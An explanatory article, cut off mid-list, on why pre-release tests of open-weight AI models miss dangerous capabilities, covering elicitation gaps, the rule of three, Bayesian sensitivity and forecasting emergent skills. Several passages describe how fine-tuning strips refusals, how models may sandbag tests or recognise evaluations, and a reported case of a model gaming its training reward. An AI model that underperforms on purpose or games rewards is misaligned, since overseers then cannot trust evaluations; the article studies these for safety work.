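# Testing open-weight AI models for unplanned dangerous capabilities before release

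## Open weights, capability tests and why tests miss things

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Some developers test such models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. This testing has to happen before release because nobody can recall the weights once other people have copies.

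Testing is hardest for unplanned capabilities, which are things a model can do, or that others can easily make it do, that its developers did not train for or expect. General-purpose models learn from huge collections of text, and their developers do not choose each resulting skill. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes skills that appear unexpectedly during training and that even someone who knew every detail of the training would struggle to predict.

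### What publishing the weights changes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a much shorter program that applies them. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly each unit in a neural network acts on the next. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the network predicts its training text well, and the weights then hold what the model has learned. The program runs the model by turning a prompt into numbers, passing them through the network layer by layer and calculating a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Anyone with the parameters, the program and suitable hardware can do this without the developer's help.

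Companies can give people access to a model without publishing its weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of options. At the closed end, only the developer uses the model. Further along, the public uses it through an application such as a chatbot, or through a programming interface (API) to which customers' software sends requests. Some APIs also let customers train the model further on their own data. In all these cases the model is hosted, meaning that its weights stay on servers the owner controls. At the open end, the developer publishes the weights, sometimes with the training code and data. Most open-weight models lack these additions, and some, such as Llama, have restrictive licences, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for them.

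People who have the weights can run the model offline, so sensitive data and requests stay on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. Fine-tuning lets a small organisation adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes without paying to train one from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models.

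The same procedure removes refusals. A model declines to help with a crime because its developer trained it to decline, and further training can undo that. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, says that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. Users can also build a scaffold around the model, which is software that gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line, splits up its work and checks its output. Customers of a hosted model build scaffolds too, but the model's owner can see the requests those scaffolds send.

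The developer of an open-weight model gives up that view and several other controls. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that filters for harmful requests and answers are separate programs, which a user who runs the model at home can leave out. The developer also cannot monitor use centrally, enforce rules about it, or patch or withdraw copies that people have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

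### From a threat to a score

*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, describes how a dangerous-capability test works. Evaluators work out how a future system could cause harm. They identify precursor capabilities, which a model would show before it had the dangerous one, and design tasks that require them. Then they try to get the model to do the tasks. If it ever succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place. Such a task is a proxy evaluation, a harmless substitute for a dangerous task that evaluators cannot set because doing so would be illegal or would itself create the danger.

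Tern is an imaginary model used here as an example. Its developer built it to help programmers with everyday code and plans to publish the weights.

One threat is a person with no laboratory training who uses the model's advice to grow a pathogen. They would need help whenever an experiment failed, so skill at troubleshooting is a plausible precursor. The evaluators write a hundred questions about harmless work, such as putting the gene for a fluorescent protein into an ordinary laboratory strain of bacteria. A typical question describes a dish on which nothing grew and asks which step most likely went wrong. Biologists have agreed on the answers in advance, and Tern's score is the share it gets right. If Tern scores above a threshold the evaluators have already fixed, such as the average score of trained technicians, the developer has to investigate further or hold back the weights.

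For cybersecurity, the usual proxy is a capture-the-flag exercise. The evaluators set up an isolated practice server with a known flaw and hide a string of text, the flag, in a file that outsiders should not be able to read. Tern gets a command line and a time limit. If it returns the flag, it has found and used the flaw, and a short program can confirm this without human judgement. The score is the share of exercises solved, and the threshold might be 20 out of 40.

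Each step from identifying a threat to setting a threshold depends on judgement. Evaluators may have imagined the wrong threat, or the proxy may measure something other than the intended capability. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that multiple-choice tests often reward shortcuts, which inflates scores. The method in *Declare and Justify* also assumes that the gap between the precursor and the full capability, in time and computing power, is large enough for evaluators to detect the precursor first. Evaluators can keep testing a hosted model after launch, but for an open-weight model the gap must be large enough on release day to cover everything users will later do to the weights.

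### Elicitation and its gap

A model's score also depends on how hard the evaluators try to make it show the most it can do. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve prompts, tools, repeated sampling or further training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, connecting it to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

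A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Let S(m) be the score that Tern reaches on a given test when someone uses method m. A method can be a prompt, a scaffold, a number of attempts, a round of fine-tuning or any mix of these. Let T be the set of methods that the evaluators tried before release, and U the set of all methods that users will ever try on the same weights. Then:

- reported score = the highest S(m) for any m in T
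- score on which the risk depends = the highest S(m) for any m in U
- elicitation gap = the second score minus the first

Suppose Tern solves 12 of the 40 capture-the-flag exercises with one attempt at each. The developer reports 30%, below the threshold of 50%. A year later, a user runs the same weights with a debugger and ten attempts per exercise, and Tern solves 24, or 60%, which is above the threshold. The elicitation gap is 30 percentage points.

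On release day the developer knows T but can only guess at U. Each new method that someone tries on the weights can raise the best score reached so far but can never lower it. After the developer publishes the weights and the test report, the difference between the reported score and the best score anyone has reached therefore stays the same or grows, until it equals the full elicitation gap. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point when it calls the result of a safety evaluation a lower bound on the potential risk.

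The size of U depends on who the users are. AISI uses elicitation experiments to model attackers who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. That makes sense for a hosted model, where each attacker mostly has to work alone and the owner can monitor them. With open weights, one skilled person can do the work and share the result. People already do this to remove refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models fine-tuned to disable the safeguards. An evaluator who considers only what a novice could get out of Tern will therefore set U too small.

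### Four ways to miss a capability

Suppose Tern's training data happened to include manuals and code for industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. As a result, the model is good, or nearly good, at finding flaws in controllers that an attacker could exploit. The tests before release can miss this unplanned ability in four ways.

The simplest reason tests miss a capability is that no one tests the domain. Tern's evaluators ask about bacteria and set exercises on web servers, but they test nothing involving industrial controllers. They therefore have no score for that domain, and more effort on the web exercises would not have helped. Bengio and colleagues count this among the basic limits of testing before release, since general-purpose models have too many possible uses for anyone to test every way they could fail.

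A second possibility is weak elicitation. In this case the evaluators include controllers, but they give Tern one prompt, one attempt and no way to run the code it writes. Tern fails, but users who have a simulator and keep trying later succeed. Elicitation can also be weak because some models perform below their ability when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator who does not check for it will mistake the low score for the model's real ability.

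Refusals can also hide the skill. Tern's safety training leads it to decline most requests that mention attacking a controller, and the scoring program marks each refusal as a failed exercise. The low score then reflects Tern's willingness and doesn't show whether it could do the exercises. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures willingness and ability separately, then estimates how dangerous a model is in effect by multiplying its readiness to answer dangerous questions by its ability on benign ones. If Tern complies with 5% of dangerous requests and gets 60% of the benign questions right, the product is 3%. Once someone has trained the refusals away, the product approaches 60%, although Tern has learned nothing new. The method is rough and overstates the danger if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at the benign ones used in their place.

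The more direct remedy is to test a helpful-only version of the model, whose refusals the developer has trained away or never trained in, so that evaluators can measure capability. Bowen and colleagues explain that developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, in which case no such version exists until someone builds it. They want developers to test both the helpful-only version and the finished one, because the two tests measure different things. If the helpful-only version is dangerous and the finished one refuses reliably, a hosted launch with restrictions may be safe, but publishing the weights would not be.

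Finally, a model may gain the skill after release, through further training or new tools. Say a thorough test confirms that Tern cannot exploit a controller on release day, whatever the prompt. Six months later, someone fine-tunes it on several thousand solved exercises, or connects it to a searchable library of controller manuals, and now it can. If the developer could have run the same fine-tuning before release, the miss was partly due to weak elicitation. For this reason, AISI calls measuring worst-case capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before an open-weight release. OpenAI applied this practice, also called malicious fine-tuning, to gpt-oss. It cannot cover data, tools or techniques that do not yet exist.

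### What the developer can still correct

Whether a miss stays a miss depends on where the weights are. The table follows Tern's skill with controllers through both kinds of launch.

| Why the tests missed it | If Tern is hosted | If Tern's weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| No one tested controllers | The owner can spot the requests in its logs, run the missing test, then filter or retrain | The developer can run the missing test but cannot change the copies |
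| Weak elicitation | The owner can retest as methods improve, and limit attempts or tools in the meantime | The developer can retest and warn; users keep the stronger method |
| Refusals masked the skill | The owner can repair refusals that users get round, add filters and close accounts | Users can remove the refusals permanently |
| Training or tools came later | The owner decides whether customers may fine-tune, and can cut off a harmful scaffold | The developer has no say over either |

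The owner of a hosted model can thus still act on all four, while the developer of an open-weight model can correct none of them in copies that others already hold. But the owner must first notice the problem, and cannot undo harm that came before the fix. The owner must also keep the weights secret, since a thief could strip the safeguards just as a downloader can. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

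An open-weight developer still has some options after release. AISI notes that halting downloads slows a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can get users to abandon the old version sooner. Removing the model from the main hosting sites deters many casual misusers, though not a determined one who finds another copy. Open weights also bring in more testers. Outside researchers can fine-tune the model and examine its internals, which the owner of a hosted model seldom allows, so they may discover Tern's skill with controllers sooner than they would have through an API. They can then warn the manufacturers, who can fix the controllers even though nobody can fix the copies of Tern already downloaded.

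## What a test that finds nothing can prove

When developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, their evidence is often a clean result, meaning that evaluators tried to make the model do something dangerous and it never succeeded. How much a clean result proves depends on how many times the evaluators tried and how likely their test was to find the capability if the model had it.

### Zero successes in n attempts

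Tern's evaluators give it one exercise, breaking into a simulated pump controller, and run it 100 times. Every attempt fails. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and assume that p stays the same throughout and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, an unbroken run of failures would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out every p that gives such a run a chance below 5%, which leaves an upper limit with 95% confidence:

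- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

If a test finds nothing in 100 attempts, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a large series, or 12 in 100 for a small one.

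A success rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore consistent with Tern's result, since 100 attempts at that rate would all fail about 90% of the time. But a user who tries 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This follows from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for k independent attempts with success rate p, which *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses to study repeated sampling. With open weights, there is no owner to limit the number of attempts, and the user pays only for computing. The evaluators would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000.

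The 63% figure matters only if the user can tell which attempt worked. A short program can check whether an exploit gave access to the controller, but a novice who asks for a thousand laboratory protocols may be unable to identify the correct one. Repeated sampling is therefore a bigger worry in cybersecurity than in biology.

Very low success rates occur in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed earlier data on language models attempting 128 mathematics problems, and on attempts to get leading models to give forbidden answers to 159 harmful prompts. In most of these data sets, a small fraction of tasks had extremely low success rates per attempt. When the rate is below one divided by the number of samples, evaluators will usually see only failures, just as they would if the model could not do the task at all.

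*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution for estimating risks too rare to appear in a test. The method estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, even when the model has not given one, and extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to much larger numbers of queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the misuse forecasts cover only adversaries who do not adapt. Users of open weights can adapt their prompts and can also fine-tune the model, which changes the probabilities.

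### What counts as a trial

In 3/n, n is the number of independent trials, which can be far smaller than the number of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that test writers often produce families of prompts from a few templates, and a model that fails on one prompt in a family tends to fail on the others. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within families. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test of 520 prompts then gives about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from about 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur also warns that an expert who improvises an attack over a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one trial.

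A clean result also puts an upper limit on the success rate only under the conditions tested. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that engineers cannot apply a reliability figure from one environment to another. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in every 5,000 years of running, too rarely for any feasible test to have found most of them.

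*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves this point for tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. If deployment puts users in situations that the evaluation barely sampled, the error in the estimated risk cannot fall below a certain floor, even when evaluators adapt each query to earlier answers. An open-weight developer can get around this limit by probing the model's internals, but the harder problem on release day is that many of the conditions in which people will use the model do not exist yet. In the notation introduced for elicitation, 3/n bounds the success rate only for a method m that the evaluators tried, not for other methods that users will try.

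### From a clean result to a probability

Bayes' rule can give the probability that Tern is dangerous, which the rule of three does not. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) applies it to the question of whether a long run of successful software tests means that the program has no faults or that the tests are poor at finding them. The rule combines the probability of a fault before testing, called the prior, with the probability that the tests reveal a fault if there is one. For dangerous capabilities, the second probability is the test's sensitivity.

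The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a model like Tern has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, and that the test has a sensitivity of 70%. Assume also that the test never raises a false alarm and that a model has at most one dangerous capability. Out of 1,000 such models:

- 100 have the capability. The test catches 70 and misses 30.
- 900 do not have it, and all of them pass.
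- 930 models pass in total, of which 30 are dangerous. That is 3.2%.

The clean result has cut the probability that the model is dangerous by about two thirds. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 dangerous models have their capability in domains nobody tested. All 50 pass, and the test misses 15 of the other 50. Dangerous models then account for 65 of the 965 clean results, so the probability after a clean result is 6.7%.

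If π is the prior probability that the model has a dangerous capability, s is the test's sensitivity, and c is the share of the prior in tested domains, then the probability of a dangerous capability after a clean result is π(1 − cs) / (1 − πcs). The table keeps π at 10% and varies s and c.

| Sensitivity in tested domains | All of the prior in tested domains | Half of the prior in untested domains |
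|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 5.3% |

Better elicitation helps a great deal in the middle column but very little in the right-hand one. When half of the prior probability lies in untested domains, even a perfect test leaves a more than 5% chance that the model has a dangerous capability. A developer in that position would gain more by testing new domains than by testing the familiar ones more thoroughly.

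The number of attempts affects a test's sensitivity. If having the capability means succeeding once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts has a sensitivity of just under 10%. A clean result then lowers the probability that the model has the capability only from 10% to 9.1%.

Assuming that a model has at most one dangerous capability lets us divide the prior between domains and add up the parts. We also assume no false alarms, so every harmless model passes. If the test wrongly flagged some harmless models, fewer of them would pass, and a clean result would be slightly less reassuring.

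The prior matters just as much, and evidence about it is scarce. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior built around that figure and reach a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, which rests mostly on experience with the old agent.

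A developer can reason in the same way about a skill that earlier models still lacked after years of public use. No such record exists for capabilities that no one has thought of. Someone who starts with a prior of 1% ends at 0.3% after a clean test with 70% sensitivity, while someone who starts at 50% ends at 23%, so the test cannot settle their disagreement. The decision to publish also depends on how much harm a missed capability could do and what would be lost by waiting.

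### Evaluators who stand in for the users

One can argue from a clean result without estimating the test's sensitivity directly. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that gives an upper bound on how dangerously a model will perform in a particular deployment. A raw score is only a lower bound, so something more is needed to turn it into an upper one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that protective measures must go beyond what the tests demonstrated, and that nobody can be certain how far.

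In the Redwood Research essay, the developer replaces the people who might misuse the model with a "bounding adversary", a team of evaluators who are at least as capable. If this team has more skill, more time and equally good tools, and still cannot get the model to do the dangerous task, the expected attackers should fail too. The best score from the evaluators' methods is then at least as high as the best from the users' methods, so the elicitation gap is zero or negative.

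The essay gives the example of a red team, a group that plays the attacker, with 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers all the likely lone terrorists combined, and each member is probably more skilled. A developer can then judge with some confidence whether the bound holds by comparing labour and skill, even if nobody knows the test's sensitivity.

The model itself may also perform below its ability, which the essay treats as a separate problem. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, but this can fail if the developer can't afford enough examples or if the model does best with strategies that no human would think to demonstrate. Even a skilled team can therefore get a low score from a model that has the capability.

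The substitution works for what the essay calls a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. An open-weight release isn't stationary, because over several years researchers will find better ways to fine-tune models and build scaffolds, and some of these will make old weights more dangerous. The author doubts that any developer could assemble a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". A red team of 100 would be far smaller than that community and would have to match techniques that nobody has invented yet.

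A researcher who publishes a better training method for ordinary programming may unintentionally improve Tern's attacks, and a lone attacker can use that method even if they couldn't have invented it. This weakens the objection that the comparison exaggerates the threat because hardly anyone in that community wants to attack pump controllers. According to the essay, a red team can keep up with lone attackers by reading the same publications. That protects people only if the team tests again after each advance and the developer can act on what it finds.

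The essay offers two remedies, forecasting and monitoring improvements in capability. To forecast, a developer estimates how much future methods will add to the model's performance and leaves a margin for it. To monitor, the developer repeats the elicitation at intervals, treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones. Monitoring protects people as long as the software "remains secure on developer servers", because the developer can then respond to a worrying result. That condition no longer holds once the developer publishes the weights, so the safety of an open release depends on a forecast that covers the whole time people use them.

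### Gaps along a scale of danger

How much harm a gap in testing does depends on where it falls. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, study this with a mathematical model of tests on a series of increasingly capable AI systems. It makes these assumptions:

- Danger lies on a single scale, y, and every test targets some level on it.
- A function r(y) describes how well the tests cover each level. It is a rate per unit of danger, so it can be greater than 1.
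- The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger.
- There are no false alarms. A test for a level that the system has not reached always comes back clean.

Suppose the developer has set a danger threshold y\* and a system has reached a higher level Y. Only tests for levels between y\* and Y can reveal that the system has crossed the threshold. Tests for lower levels cannot show this, and tests for higher levels will find nothing because the system has not reached those levels. The chance that all the tests in between miss the crossing is exp(−A), where A is the area under r(y) from y\* to Y.

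If a system has reached level 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and r is 0.5 everywhere, then A is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is about 8%. If coverage instead drops to r = 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because the evaluators ran out of money for harder tests, A falls to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. Stronger tests below level 6, with r at 2, reduce the chance of a miss to about 9%, but only because they also cover levels 5 to 6. When Bova and colleagues move the threshold past the point where coverage drops, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% for strong and weak tests alike.

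Thin coverage also makes evaluators underestimate danger, an error Bova and colleagues call bias. With constant coverage, the average shortfall settles at about 1/r, which is half a point for the strong tests and two points for the weak ones. Above level 6, where coverage drops, the shortfall grows quickly. Evaluators who have tracked danger well for years could then fall far behind without their results showing it.

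Weak or missing tests also delay detection. If danger rises by one point per time step and coverage stays constant, strong tests detect that a system has crossed the threshold after half a step on average, and weak tests after one and a half, not counting the cases they miss. If there are no tests around the threshold, the chance of detection stays at zero until systems reach the next level of danger that has tests. Any developer who publishes weights during that interval will have test results that show no danger.

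The numbers are illustrative, and several of the assumptions are optimistic. The formula treats the tests as independent, so missing a danger at one level does not affect the chance of missing it at the next. In practice, the same team often runs all the tests with the same scaffold, and weak elicitation can cause all of them to miss the danger. The real chance of a miss would then be higher than the formula gives. A single scale also leaves out combinations of skills that are more dangerous together, and an unplanned capability may lie in a domain the scale does not cover.

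Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they could not work out r(y) for real evaluations. They looked at tests by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that evaluate advanced models, and found that false alarms were plausible and that the rate of missed capabilities could change as systems improved. Developers can use their model to see which gaps do the most damage, but not to work out how likely their own tests are to miss something.

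### What a real figure for sensitivity would require

The 70% in the Bayes example is invented. To replace it with a measurement, a developer would first have to define what the test should detect. "Tern can break into a controller" could mean that it succeeds once in ten attempts on release day, or once in a thousand attempts after a month of fine-tuning. The same test could have a sensitivity of 90% for the first and 10% for the second.

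The next step is to test a positive control, Kaur's term for a model known to have the capability. The evaluators run the whole test procedure on it and record how often they detect the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. One source of positive controls is models in which experimenters have hidden a capability to see how often others find it, as in *The Elicitation Game*.

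The rule for zero events also applies to misses. If the evaluators detect the skill in 10 out of 10 independent controls, they can be 95% confident only that sensitivity is above 74%. To show that it is above 95%, they would need 59 detections out of 59, each from a separate, full test campaign. The controls must also resemble the models under test. If a model behaves differently from the controls because it recognises the evaluation, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

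Developers would also need to know the false alarm rate. If a procedure flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, a clean result lowers a 10% prior probability that a model is dangerous to 1.2%. If it flags 85% of harmless models, a clean result lowers that probability only to 6.9%, because the procedure hardly distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. Measuring the false alarm rate requires models known to be harmless, and Kaur considers this rate harder to estimate than sensitivity.

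Positive controls cannot show how much of the prior probability of a dangerous capability lies in domains nobody tested, because testers can only build controls for capabilities they have thought of. They also cannot show how much capability future methods will draw out of the same weights. The best available evidence on that comes from older open-weight models, whose users have had years to improve on the developers' own tests.

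## Forecasting and searching for capabilities nobody aimed for

A developer can try to forecast what skills a model will have, or search the finished model for skills that nobody put on the list. Both methods aim to shrink the share of the prior probability that lies in untested domains.

### The argument over sudden emergence

Language models get steadily better at predicting text as developers add computing power and data. In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which models instead stayed at chance level until they reached a certain size, and then improved quickly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. Researchers called these skills emergent abilities. Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative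 Models* that they were a safety problem, because a dangerous capability might appear just as suddenly in the next, larger model.

Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, explains that the jumps can disappear when researchers plot a smoother quantity, such as the probability a model gives to each correct fragment of the answer.

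Suppose Tern's developer trains six versions of the model, each with more computing power than the last, and tests each one on a ten-step attack on a pump controller. If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability q¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
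| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

With ten attempts per version, a developer who counts only finished attacks will probably see none from the first three versions, about one from the fourth and nine from the last, which looks like a sudden jump. Scoring each step instead gives the developer an almost straight line that they can extend.

The jump matters even though the line is smooth, because an attack that fails at step nine does not open the valve. The same arithmetic applies to a single set of weights. If someone builds a scaffold that lets Tern detect a failed step and retry it once, accuracy per step rises from 70% to 91%, and the chance of finishing the attack rises from 2.8% to 39% without any further training.

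The choice of metric does not explain every jump. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored models by probability on two standard benchmarks, and the scores still stayed flat and then rose sharply. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked small models through training, running each size ten times from different random weights. On simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. This happened at a different point in each run, and in some runs of the smallest models it never happened. The jump came when the model learned attention patterns that determine which earlier parts of the text it draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues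 transferred those patterns into the previous saved copy, it gained most of the skill too.

These models are far smaller than leading ones, and at the two largest sizes all ten runs learned to continue the sequence, so chance may matter less at the frontier. Still, some jumps reflect real changes inside the model. Scoring partial progress will make many skills easier to forecast, but a curve that has been flat so far could later rise.

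### Fine-tuning to see a skill early

Once models do somewhat better than chance on a task, forecasters can extend the trend. Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which every existing model is still at chance. They found that a model fine-tuned on a task starts to succeed at a smaller scale than one given only a few examples in its prompt, and that with more training examples, even weaker models start to succeed.

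They describe a model's scale by its loss, L, which measures how badly it predicts text. The score stays on a floor, B, until the loss falls below a threshold, E, and then rises in a straight line:

- score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

- E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The forecaster takes copies of a small model saved at different points in training, fine-tunes each one on different amounts of data, and fits the constants to the scores. The forecaster then sets D, the amount of fine-tuning data, to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

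Snell and colleagues fitted the curve using models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted threshold was close to the real one on all four benchmarks. They could forecast skill at school mathematics problems and a broad multiple-choice exam from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power of the first model to show it. They needed models with about half for common-sense questions and judgements of grammar. OpenAI has forecast scores across a thousandfold increase in computing power, but for tasks on which its models already had some success.

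The researchers also applied the method to a difficult programming benchmark that even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, almost always failed. They forecast that models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test the forecast.

The method may not transfer to models with a different design or to models trained on another model's outputs. Snell and colleagues also expect it to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. For unplanned capabilities, the larger obstacle is that the forecaster has to supply the task. Tern's developer would have to suspect a skill with industrial controllers, then collect perhaps several hundred solved exercises for the smallest useful experiment.

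Fine-tuning also matters for the release decision, because users may fine-tune Tern and get a skill that would otherwise appear only in a larger model. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning draws out an ability already in the weights or speeds up the learning of a new one, but the difference hardly matters when deciding whether to publish, since users may get the skill either way.

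A more recent approach is to look for warning signs inside a model while it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models and recorded when each learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in its text. An internal component that attends to the previous word always formed before this skill, giving a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. Howe then built an artificial language in which the component was useful for something else. The component gave a false warning in all ten runs in which Howe had made the skill impossible to learn. Combining it with a second signal removed these errors, but that required a good understanding of how the skill works. Howe claims success only for named capabilities with known precursors in small models, so the method is still far from forecasting when a model will be able to write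 an exploit.

### Extrapolating from rare outputs

Jones and colleagues use extrapolation to forecast dangers that a finished model shows too rarely for a test to catch. Their method extrapolates from the ten test queries most likely to draw out a particular harmful answer, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. In their data, the logarithm of the highest probability usually shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

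For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the chance rises to about 1 in 460 (10⁻²·⁶⁷) for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 (10⁻¹·⁷⁸) for the worst of 100,000. A developer who ran only the first 1,000 queries and saw no harmful answer would still have good reason to worry.

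Jones and colleagues tried this on instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query came within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they falsely reassure the developer. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

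Measuring small probabilities directly takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) needed fewer because they sampled from an altered copy of the model. They shifted its internal activations so that it complied with harmful requests more often, then weighted each answer to reflect how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. For comparison, they also sampled the original models directly. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

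This sensitivity to wording is a problem for any forecast based on a fixed set of queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that such a forecast will tend to be too low if people later use a rare kind of input that the test set lacked. The misuse experiments largely measure how often a model's refusals fail, which matters little once users have trained the refusals away. The same statistics could forecast how often Tern completes an exploit, but someone would first have to choose the exploit and write a program to check for it.

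*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the problem of finding behaviour that nobody had named. The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated auditor then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a test on past releases, the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", a new way that GPT-5.1 gamed its training reward, before that model launched.

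Predicting how often such behaviour would occur was harder. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The forecast was too low mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the live system closely enough.

An open-weight developer may have no such conversations to replay. Public chat collections gave weaker but still useful forecasts. However, the conversations come from people using earlier models, who had little reason to ask for things those models could not do, so replaying them is better suited to finding new misbehaviour in ordinary use than new dangerous skills.

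### Using one model to probe another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, hand the job of inventing tests to a model. They call this model the scientist and the model under test the subject. The two can be the same model. The procedure repeats four steps:

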